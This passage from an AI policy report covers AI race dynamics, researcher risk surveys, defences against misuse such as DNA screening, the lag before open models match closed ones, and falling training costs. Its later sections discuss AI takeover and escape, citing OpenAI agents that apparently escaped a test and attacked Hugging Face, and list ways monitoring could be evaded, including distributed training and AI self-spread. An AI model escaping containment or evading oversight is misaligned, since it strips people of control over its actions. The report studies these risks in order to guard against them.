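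The percentages are illustrations, since nobody can measure *D*, *e* or *k* for a real company. The model has one race, one winner and one possible disaster, so it leaves out small accidents that everyone might learn from. It assumes that the leader knows how the rival sees the risk, and that each team can see how many precautions the other is taking. It also assumes that the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down, and that any team that saw some risk would take full precautions if it had no rival. Real companies also cut back on safety to save money, and some would be careless even without competition. The model also leaves out laws, malicious users and stolen weights.

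### Knowing how close a rival is

Another, less intuitive result in the paper is that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table gives results from their formulas for teams with full enmity whose capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the safety scale.

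| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting safety would win the race, but it knows that doing so would make its own AI more dangerous. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows it must cut safety to stay ahead. A leader far ahead can be more careful, but the added danger in close races outweighs this benefit. Ignorance is therefore the safest case throughout the paper. Public information can be safer than private information, where each team knows only its own capability, when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill.

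In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers knew almost nothing about how capable any team was, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results with each new model, and rivals can try it the same day, so the case in which teams know each other's capabilities looks more realistic.

This seems to contradict Askell and colleagues, who recommend openness because companies need to see what others are doing in order to trust them. But the two papers are mostly about different kinds of information. A company can publish its safety methods, its accidents and its evidence of danger, which would raise *k*, without revealing how close it is to the next breakthrough. The two kinds of information sometimes overlap. For example, a report that a model can now break into power grids is evidence of danger, but it also reveals the company's progress to competitors.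 Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy about progress makes agreements between teams harder to reach.

### What AI researchers believe

Surveys can show whether AI researchers take the risk seriously and how much they disagree about it, but not how much of the true risk they recognize, because nobody knows what the true risk is. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran a large recent survey. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

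The researchers estimated the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts combined 1,489 answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for 2023. The median doubled while the mean rose only slightly, which suggests that concern grew more among moderate researchers than among the most worried.

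Respondents were split on which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% favoured more safety research. About 70% were seriously concerned that dangerous groups would get powerful tools such as engineered viruses, while 46% were seriously concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. This weakens the argument from self-interest, which relies mainly on developers fearing their own systems.

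The survey has limits. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and people who worry about AI may be more inclined to answer. Staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write anything. A researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still name something else as their main concern.

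Newer evidence is thinner. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced development, and that about 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping.

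In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they ranked competitive dynamics among the five sources of the most severe harm over the next five years. They assigned the most responsibility for reducing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other governance bodies. They also estimated that, even with practical countermeasures, five kinds of risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

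These surveys are good evidence that the field has heard of the danger. But the median researcher's opinion matters less to the race than that of the least worried team with a chance of winning. About half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk below 10%, and a third wanted to go faster, so a company could easily recruit its whole leadership from people who want to speed up.

### If the worried leave

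Awareness may also change who does the work. The people most frightened of a project are the most likely to quit, and those who remain may be less cautious on average. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and endorsed Coxon's warning in September. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, another former DeepMind researcher, also turned down offers from other AI companies.

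The effect could be large over ten years. Suppose half of a company's staff are worried, and that each year 20% of the worried and 5% of the others leave. If half of the replacements are worried too, the worried share would still fall to about 35% after five years and 28% after ten. It would fall faster if the company preferred to hire people who were not worried.

Some people who worry about AI risk stay at the companies developing AI because they want to reduce that risk, while others leave. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania covered the series. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought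 AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and safety staff are over-represented, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common either choice is.

People who leave can also spread awareness. Coxon's resignation prompted researchers at several companies to speak publicly about the risk, which reached people an internal memo would not have. But he can no longer object to a release from inside the company. Nanda's reason for staying is sound if safety staff can change what their company does, though it is also convenient for him to believe this because he has a good job. His colleague Mary Phuong told the interviewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

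Companies face the same choice. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. In the race model, a trailing team has a selfish reason to do this. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.25 and full awareness on both sides, the leader has an 80% chance of success while both teams race. The trailing team values that success at 0.75, so its expected value is 0.6. If it withdraws, the leader can take full precautions, and the trailing team's expected value rises to 0.75.

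Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, thinks companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate. He says they could simply stop. In the two-team model, stopping can be better than racing even for the leader. Racing against a rival that sees half the risk is worth only 0.2 to the leader, while withdrawing would be worth 0.75 if the rival then slowed down and took full precautions. But a careless rival might not do so, and a third team close behind would restart the race.

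## The case for defence and adaptation

Developers' caution, national laws and export licences can fail to keep a dangerous model from someone who wants to misuse it. Supporters of defence and adaptation expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments agree to, so they would put most of the effort into making attempts at misuse fail. Power companies, hospitals and health agencies would do much of this work, and would not need the consent of the developer whose model caused the problem.

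That is an advantage when most of the risk comes from one developer. In the ten-developer example, nine careful developers and one reckless developer leave a 45% chance of disaster over ten years. If better defences stopped half of the dangerous releases from ending in disaster, the chance would fall to 26%, even if the reckless developer changed nothing.

### Why dangerous abilities get cheaper

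Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two aims a government might have. One is to limit who can build the best models at any given time, which need more and more chips. The other is to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from criminals and terrorists. The second aim gets harder every year because the cost of matching an ability falls quickly once someone has achieved it.

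*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of falling costs. The computing for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that pace, an ability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after four years and $1,000 after ten. One company's claim is weak evidence, but the draft treaty's estimate of how fast algorithms improve gives nearly the same result.

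A rule that covered everyone with $1,000 would have to cover private citizens. Toner imagines a world in which an atomic bomb needs less uranium every year, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She supports delaying the spread of a dangerous ability by a year or two, but thinks trying to prevent that spread indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive.

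The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restrictions can provide a few months' delay at most. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it. The government eventually gave up the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have weakened the defences of everyone who obeyed them.

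### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events that leads to harm. Someone develops a capability, other people get access to it, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety policy is meant to break the chain at development or access. Adaptation is meant to break it at a later step, on the assumption that development and access will happen.

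Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping that someone will give away a password. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its staff's contact details (avoidance). It can stop the attempt from succeeding by filtering email and letting very few people open sensitive files (defence). It can also store false documents among the real ones, so that stolen plans are less useful to a foreign buyer (remedy).

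In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for relying on email filters more than on an AI model's refusals. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is advertising or committing fraud. An attacker can divide the crime into harmless-looking tasks, so a model strict enough to refuse them would be useless to honest users. This argument is good for fraud and much ordinary hacking, but weaker for requests that are alarming in themselves, such as how to make a virus more contagious, which a model can refuse without inconveniencing many people.

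In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and prefers those that don't give a central authority more power. Cleaner indoor air meets both criteria because it protects people from a virus, whoever made it, without anyone having to monitor them. Constant surveillance might also catch a terrorist, but Buterin points out that the authority in charge is often itself a source of danger.

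The table applies the three steps to two attacks. Bernardi and colleagues suggest the measures for a power grid, and most of those for a virus come from Toner and Buterin.

| Step | Cyberattack on a power grid | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defend | AI tools that find and repair flaws first | Clean indoor air, masks and early detection |
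| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Treatments and vaccines that factories can produce quickly |

### Two clocks

Defenders need to find their weaknesses, develop a remedy and install it before each capability spreads. How long they have depends on the capability lag. Toner calls this adaptation window an "adaptation buffer" and would lengthen it by delaying open releases and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders can start before the first model has them.

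An invented example shows how these timescales interact. Suppose defenders need two months to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit. Well-run companies then install the fixes on half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months, and hospitals on half of theirs every eight months. The table gives the share of systems still vulnerable when attackers get the capability.

| Defender | Six-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
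|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 25% | 3% |
| Hospitals | 71% | 42% |
| Hospitals that get help and install twice as fast | 50% | 18% |

Together, a longer lag and faster installation reduce the share of vulnerable hospitals from 71% to 18%, but neither protects them very well alone. Modest restrictions and better defences therefore complement each other, which supports Toner's position over choosing only one. The remaining 18% still matters because attackers can search for the hospitals that have not caught up.

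### Software repairs

A software company can send a security fix to millions of computers overnight at almost no cost, but installing it often takes much longer. A hospital may have to check that the fix does not disable a scanner, wait until it can safely restart a system, or replace a machine that its maker no longer supports. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

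Narayanan and Kapoor base their optimism on the example of fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of strange inputs into other software until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws faster than people can, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the development. The US defence research agency DARPA has tried to give defenders a similar advantage with AI by investing in ways to protect critical infrastructure before AI tools for finding vulnerabilities became widespread.

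Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the earlier transition was not painless, since 15-year-olds could for a time take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and want governments to pay for testing these services and to reward people who report flaws.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes AI that learns normal network activity and contains anything unusual within moments. This would help defenders who have not yet fixed a flaw, but someone still has to buy the system, connect it and deal with its false alarms. The defenders' advantage goes mainly to organisations with skilled engineers, and many of the places where an attack could kill people have very few such engineers.

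### Biological defences

Biological defences take longer because people have to test them, manufacture them and install them in buildings. Nobody can finish a vaccine against a new virus before the virus exists, so Toner recommends preparations that work against many diseases, such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

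Clean air is useful for the same reason, and partial measures can add up to a strong defence. Suppose each person with a new virus would infect three others on average. If filters and ventilation prevented half of those infections, the number would fall to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. If masks and staying at home when ill then prevented 40% of the rest, it would fall to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. But if an attacker had made the virus twice as contagious, the same defences would only reduce the number to 1.8, which would slow the outbreak but not stop it.

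Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such measures are worth having whether or not AI makes biological attacks more likely, since they also protect against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents. A government can therefore begin before it knows what AI will be able to do. But filters have to be in most crowded buildings before an outbreak starts, and renovating those buildings would take years.

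### Screening DNA orders

A person who designs a virus on a computer still needs physical DNA, which laboratories often order from specialist companies. Screening means the company compares an order with known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, but companies could ignore it. Jason Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes that responsible suppliers such as his own company pay for screening, while a supplier that skips it may win the order.

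In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the existing American framework. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
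- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Breaking the rules can mean an immediate loss of funding and up to five years without access to federal money.

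The policy will take full effect in October 2027. In early 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the adaptation window for that ability had already opened. The American government will therefore have taken more than two and a half years to put one fairly simple defence fully in place.

Even then, privately funded laboratories and individuals will be free to use a supplier that does not screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticisms from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT fears that someone could avoid the checks by splitting an order into pieces below the 50-letter limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, although many older ones are in use. Stanford's Drew Endy doubts that the agency in charge of the standards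 has enough money, but he still considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to buyers without federal funding. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Gammack warns that screening technology also has to improve, because AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the databases.

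In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and each of those catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. An order sent to a random supplier would then get through 28% of the time. If suppliers refused dangerous orders without reporting them, a buyer who tried up to five suppliers would have an 81% chance of success. If they reported every refusal and the police stopped the buyer after the first one, the chance would stay at 28%. Reporting is therefore at least as important as better detection, and the new American policy requires it.

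### Open models as a defence

Restrictions on open-weight models can also hinder defenders. A model that refuses every request to look for software flaws cannot help a hospital find flaws in its own systems, while a determined attacker can train a model that does not refuse. Anyone can adapt an open-weight model to look for flaws and run it without sending confidential records to another company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

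Narayanan and Kapoor argue that openness also prevents too much dependence on a few companies. If thousands of products use one model, a flaw in it can expose them all, as when worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. When only a few companies can build the best models, outside researchers cannot study those models closely enough for some kinds of safety research. The companies, or a government that controls them, could also gain enormous economic and political power. Buterin shares this concern about power, and wants defences that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

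Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that tests models, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it set.

Publishing the first model with a dangerous ability ends the adaptation window at once, because attackers get the model on the same day as defenders. Bernardi and colleagues would instead give defenders early access to the best systems while limiting attackers to weaker ones. *Beyond the Binary* similarly recommends opening a model only when there is credible evidence that society can manage its risks. The defensive case for open models is therefore strongest for abilities that are already widespread or that defenders have prepared for. The argument about power applies more broadly, since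 early access still lets companies decide who gets it.

### Attacks that only have to work once

Some harms may have no adequate defence. If biological defences stopped 99.9% of attacks, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeded. A company can survive the theft of a database, but a highly contagious and lethal virus could kill millions before anyone had a vaccine.

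Supporters reply that several imperfect layers of defence can make successful attacks rarer and less deadly, and that restrictions also have to work every time. But Toner admits that her approach might not prevent catastrophe. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

Buterin takes the same objection seriously and proposes two ways to buy time. He would make the owners of computers or laboratory equipment liable if an AI took over their property and used it to cause a catastrophe, giving them a strong reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Buterin calls both measures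 temporary because he expects that anything a supercomputer can do will be possible on a laptop about five years later. The second measure would also need global coordination, which adaptation is supposed to work without.

### When the AI is the attacker

Adaptation assumes that defenders can learn what a model can do before their enemies have it. If an AI system pursues goals of its own, the most capable model may be the attacker, in which case the capability lag is zero. Defenders would then have only weaker models, or copies of the attacker, which they could not trust. Toner accepts this and says that her argument covers misuse, not loss of control.

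Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences would still help. They consider a catastrophe of this kind speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also expect organisations to test an AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took orders too literally would fail early. Buterin argues that an AI would have to hack computers, release a disease or manipulate people, and that each of these methods has its own defence.

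Better security would make a takeover harder, but it is less convincing as the main protection, because a system more capable than its opponents could find a method that nobody had anticipated. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, which weakens the idea that organisations will always decide when an AI gets access to the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open models, which they favour for other reasons, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

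Bernardi and colleagues discuss a slower loss of control, in which companies and governments gradually hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Adaptation looks more promising here. Laws can require human approval for certain decisions, auditors can check the results, and officials can remove a system that performs badly. Each step can be reversed as long as people keep the skills to make the decisions themselves.

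### Defence across borders

Defence needs coordination too. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA-synthesis providers, and notes that a customer rejected by American suppliers could order from a more permissive country. One careless supplier can therefore undo the caution of the others, which is the same problem that advocates of adaptation hoped to avoid.

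They can reply fairly convincingly that screening costs AI developers almost nothing and requires neither country to give up an important interest, so governments should find it easier to accept than a limit on training. Screening may also spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt it to keep access to the American market. Most other defences still work when other countries do nothing. Fixing the security flaws in a hospital's computer network makes it safer whatever happens abroad, although a pathogen released in another country would still arrive.

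Coordination within a country may be the harder part. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a government can restrict a few AI companies with one executive order, while resilience requires legislation, money and years of cooperation among agencies, local authorities and private firms. They blame this for governments' poor record so far. By mid-2026, the largest AI companies, major DNA suppliers and members of both parties in Congress supported compulsory DNA screening, but at the end of the year the United States still did not require every supplier to screen.

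## How fast dangerous capabilities reach unrestricted actors

Defence works only if hospitals and power companies can prepare before attackers have a new capability. Timing also matters to a cautious company, which needs to know how long it can hold back before a competitor overtakes it, and to a government, which needs to know how soon a model it can't control will match the ones it regulates.

An unrestricted actor can download an open-weight model or train its own. Downloading currently gives it a capability within months of the leading companies reaching it. Only rich companies and states can afford to train a frontier model so far, but the price falls every year. The price of training would matter most if developers stopped publishing strong models.

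### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI had put the average at three months in October 2025, but the difference is too small to show a trend.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. However, Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, and the top of that range is level with the best closed model released the same week. Some of the error probably affects all models in the same direction, in which case the lag is more certain than the individual scores.

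Open models' lag in a dangerous skill may differ from their lag on a general score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

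AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Across the two kinds of test, the lag was four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

The simulated network in these tests had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Two closed models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

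Other measurements give similar figures. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the model about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in hacking for the newer GLM-5.3. The narrowing that AISI found may have stopped, or the difference may arise because Epoch uses its own tests.

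The true lag could be longer than Epoch's four months, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. However, people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting may make the models look worse than they are.

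A model can also match an older competitor but remain well behind the newest one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. In a CAISI test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore still have an advantage.

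That advantage can shrink quickly. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on important tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but that the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the programming tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for.

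Four to eight months seems a fair estimate of how long dangerous capabilities take to reach unrestricted actors in 2026. The estimate measures the time between two public releases, so defenders get longer if a developer shares a new model with them before releasing it, and no time if a thief copies the weights first.

### Training takes thousands of chips, running takes a few

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, because answering a question means processing far fewer words and doesn't update the parameters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which can be copied in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

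Running a model can also be cheap. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. A capability can therefore spread from a closed model to an open one on a server within months, and then to a home computer.

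One exception would be an ability that appears only when a model works on a problem for a very long time. Barnett notes that if this took a lot of computing, it might be possible only in large data centres, which governments could monitor.

### Why the same ability needs less compute each year

The draft treaty assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found roughly the same rate for language models between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

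Part of the difference comes from what each estimate covers. Ho and colleagues looked at pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. The MIRI estimate adds post-training, in which developers teach the model to reason or follow instructions. It also tracks whichever model reaches a given score with the least compute, and these models often learn from stronger ones, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

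The data are also limited, which matters for comparisons based on Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142.0 and took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

| Later model with at least the same score | Months later | Reduction in compute | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 3 | 8.3 times | About 4,000 times |
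| GLM-4.7 | 10 | 7.5 times | About 12 times |

The first figure is not credible as a measure of three months' progress, because DeepSeek probably used more efficient methods than Anthropic all along. Larger samples reduce the error from such differences between companies but don't remove it. The MIRI estimate is a factor of 60 per year with one way of averaging the trends and 16 with another.

Statistical models have a similar weakness. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho admits that his study treated all companies as equally efficient at any given time, and that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Companies that train their models for the tests can also make progress look faster than it is.

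Ho's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Several other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between threefold and fourfold a year, including a guess by Amodei. The higher figures seem more relevant to a company copying the leaders, and the lower ones to a group that has to work alone.

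### Ten years of falling costs

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. A chip such as the H100 might average 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, less than half the optimistic speed the draft treaty assumes. At that rate, the training run would take 10,000 chips more than nine months.

If the compute needed fell threefold every year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 (3¹⁰) in ten years. The same capability would then take 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one server with eight of today's chips could perform in six days. The table gives results for other rates, assuming chips do not improve.

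| Yearly gain | Compute needed after ten years | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.8 × 10²² FLOP | Almost a year |
| 3 times | 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 days |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 9 minutes |
| 10 times | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3 seconds |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10⁸ FLOP | Less than a millionth of a second |

At six times a year, a single chip could train the model in a little over an hour, which is hard to believe. Researchers today use roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP for small experiments on models with tens of millions of parameters. A model with 29 million parameters takes up about 60 megabytes, compared with a terabyte for the best open models, so it is too small to store most of a frontier model's knowledge. The last two rows are even harder to believe, although each uses a published estimate.

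The estimates may be right about the years they cover, but a rate that held for two years may not hold for ten. Even the row for a threefold gain is a rough guide. The uncertainty is wide enough to include both a twofold and a threefold gain per year. After ten years, a job that would take one server a year at the twofold rate would take it less than a week at the threefold rate.

### What could slow the fall

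Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions made training more efficient. They trained small models with and without various improvements and compared the compute needed to reach the same performance. Together, the ordinary improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

The switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, mattered much more, and its advantage grew with scale. An older design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to the much larger models of 2023 and estimate that efficiency has increased 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. They attribute 88% of the increase, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer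 and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

If progress depends on a few big inventions, nobody can count on a steady threefold gain. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models appears to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with ordinary Transformers. Ten more years of rapid gains might require another invention as important as the Transformer. Researchers might also need large experiments to recognise one, because its advantage could be small at first. In that case, limits on chips or training runs would also slow algorithmic progress, which strengthens the case for a treaty and export controls.

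Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small ones. This offers less protection than it seems to, because the saving, as they define it, depends on the size of the older training run being matched, and 2026 frontier models come from very large runs. A new design that works best at scale could therefore make today's frontier abilities much cheaper to reproduce, even if it did little for small models.

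Their evidence has gaps because the experiments used small models, covered no inventions after 2023, and did not test better training data or reasoning methods. The Epoch AI newsletter calls the extrapolation heroic. It also points out that AI improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

Followers might also slow down if they could learn less from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Even at Ho's rate of tenfold a year, general progress would take a year to offset a tenfold disadvantage in training compute. Companies that stay only months behind with so much less compute are probably also borrowing methods and distilling stronger models, and the leaders could make both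 harder.

Progress could speed up instead if AI systems did the research. Barnett warns that these systems could find better algorithms just by running, without a large training run that inspectors could detect.

### Training across many small sites

Training an AI model normally requires very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let separate sites exchange data less often, so they can train a model together over the internet. Barnett cites research on these methods by frontier companies and by smaller groups, one of which used them to train a model with 72 billion parameters.

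Distributed training matters most to governments that monitor only large clusters. The draft treaty would leave sites with up to 16 chips unmonitored. At the speed used above, a 16-chip site could perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so five such sites training together would reach the treaty's training limit in that time. About 500 sites, with 8,000 chips in total, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year if the slow connections between them caused no delays.

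Distributed training does not make training cheaper, since somebody still has to buy the 8,000 chips. It would therefore help a state or a wealthy company that wants to hide a project much more than it would help a small terrorist group. Falling compute requirements would eventually help both.

Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips anyone may own without inspection, or asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic. But lower limits would bring inspectors into more small organisations, and a skilled group might disguise its traffic.

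### The closing window

Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, asks how governments could lose the power to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He finds 15 ways, sorts them into four groups, and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | What could happen | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips or chip factories spread too widely to track, or owners deceive the monitors | Two difficult, one reversible |
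| Training limits | Better algorithms, new AI designs, distributed training or secret research make the limits useless | Two almost impossible, two difficult |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains or releases one, or an AI system spreads by itself | Three almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI, companies lobby against limits, states refuse inspections, nobody enforces the rules, or great powers fall out | Two difficult, three reversible |

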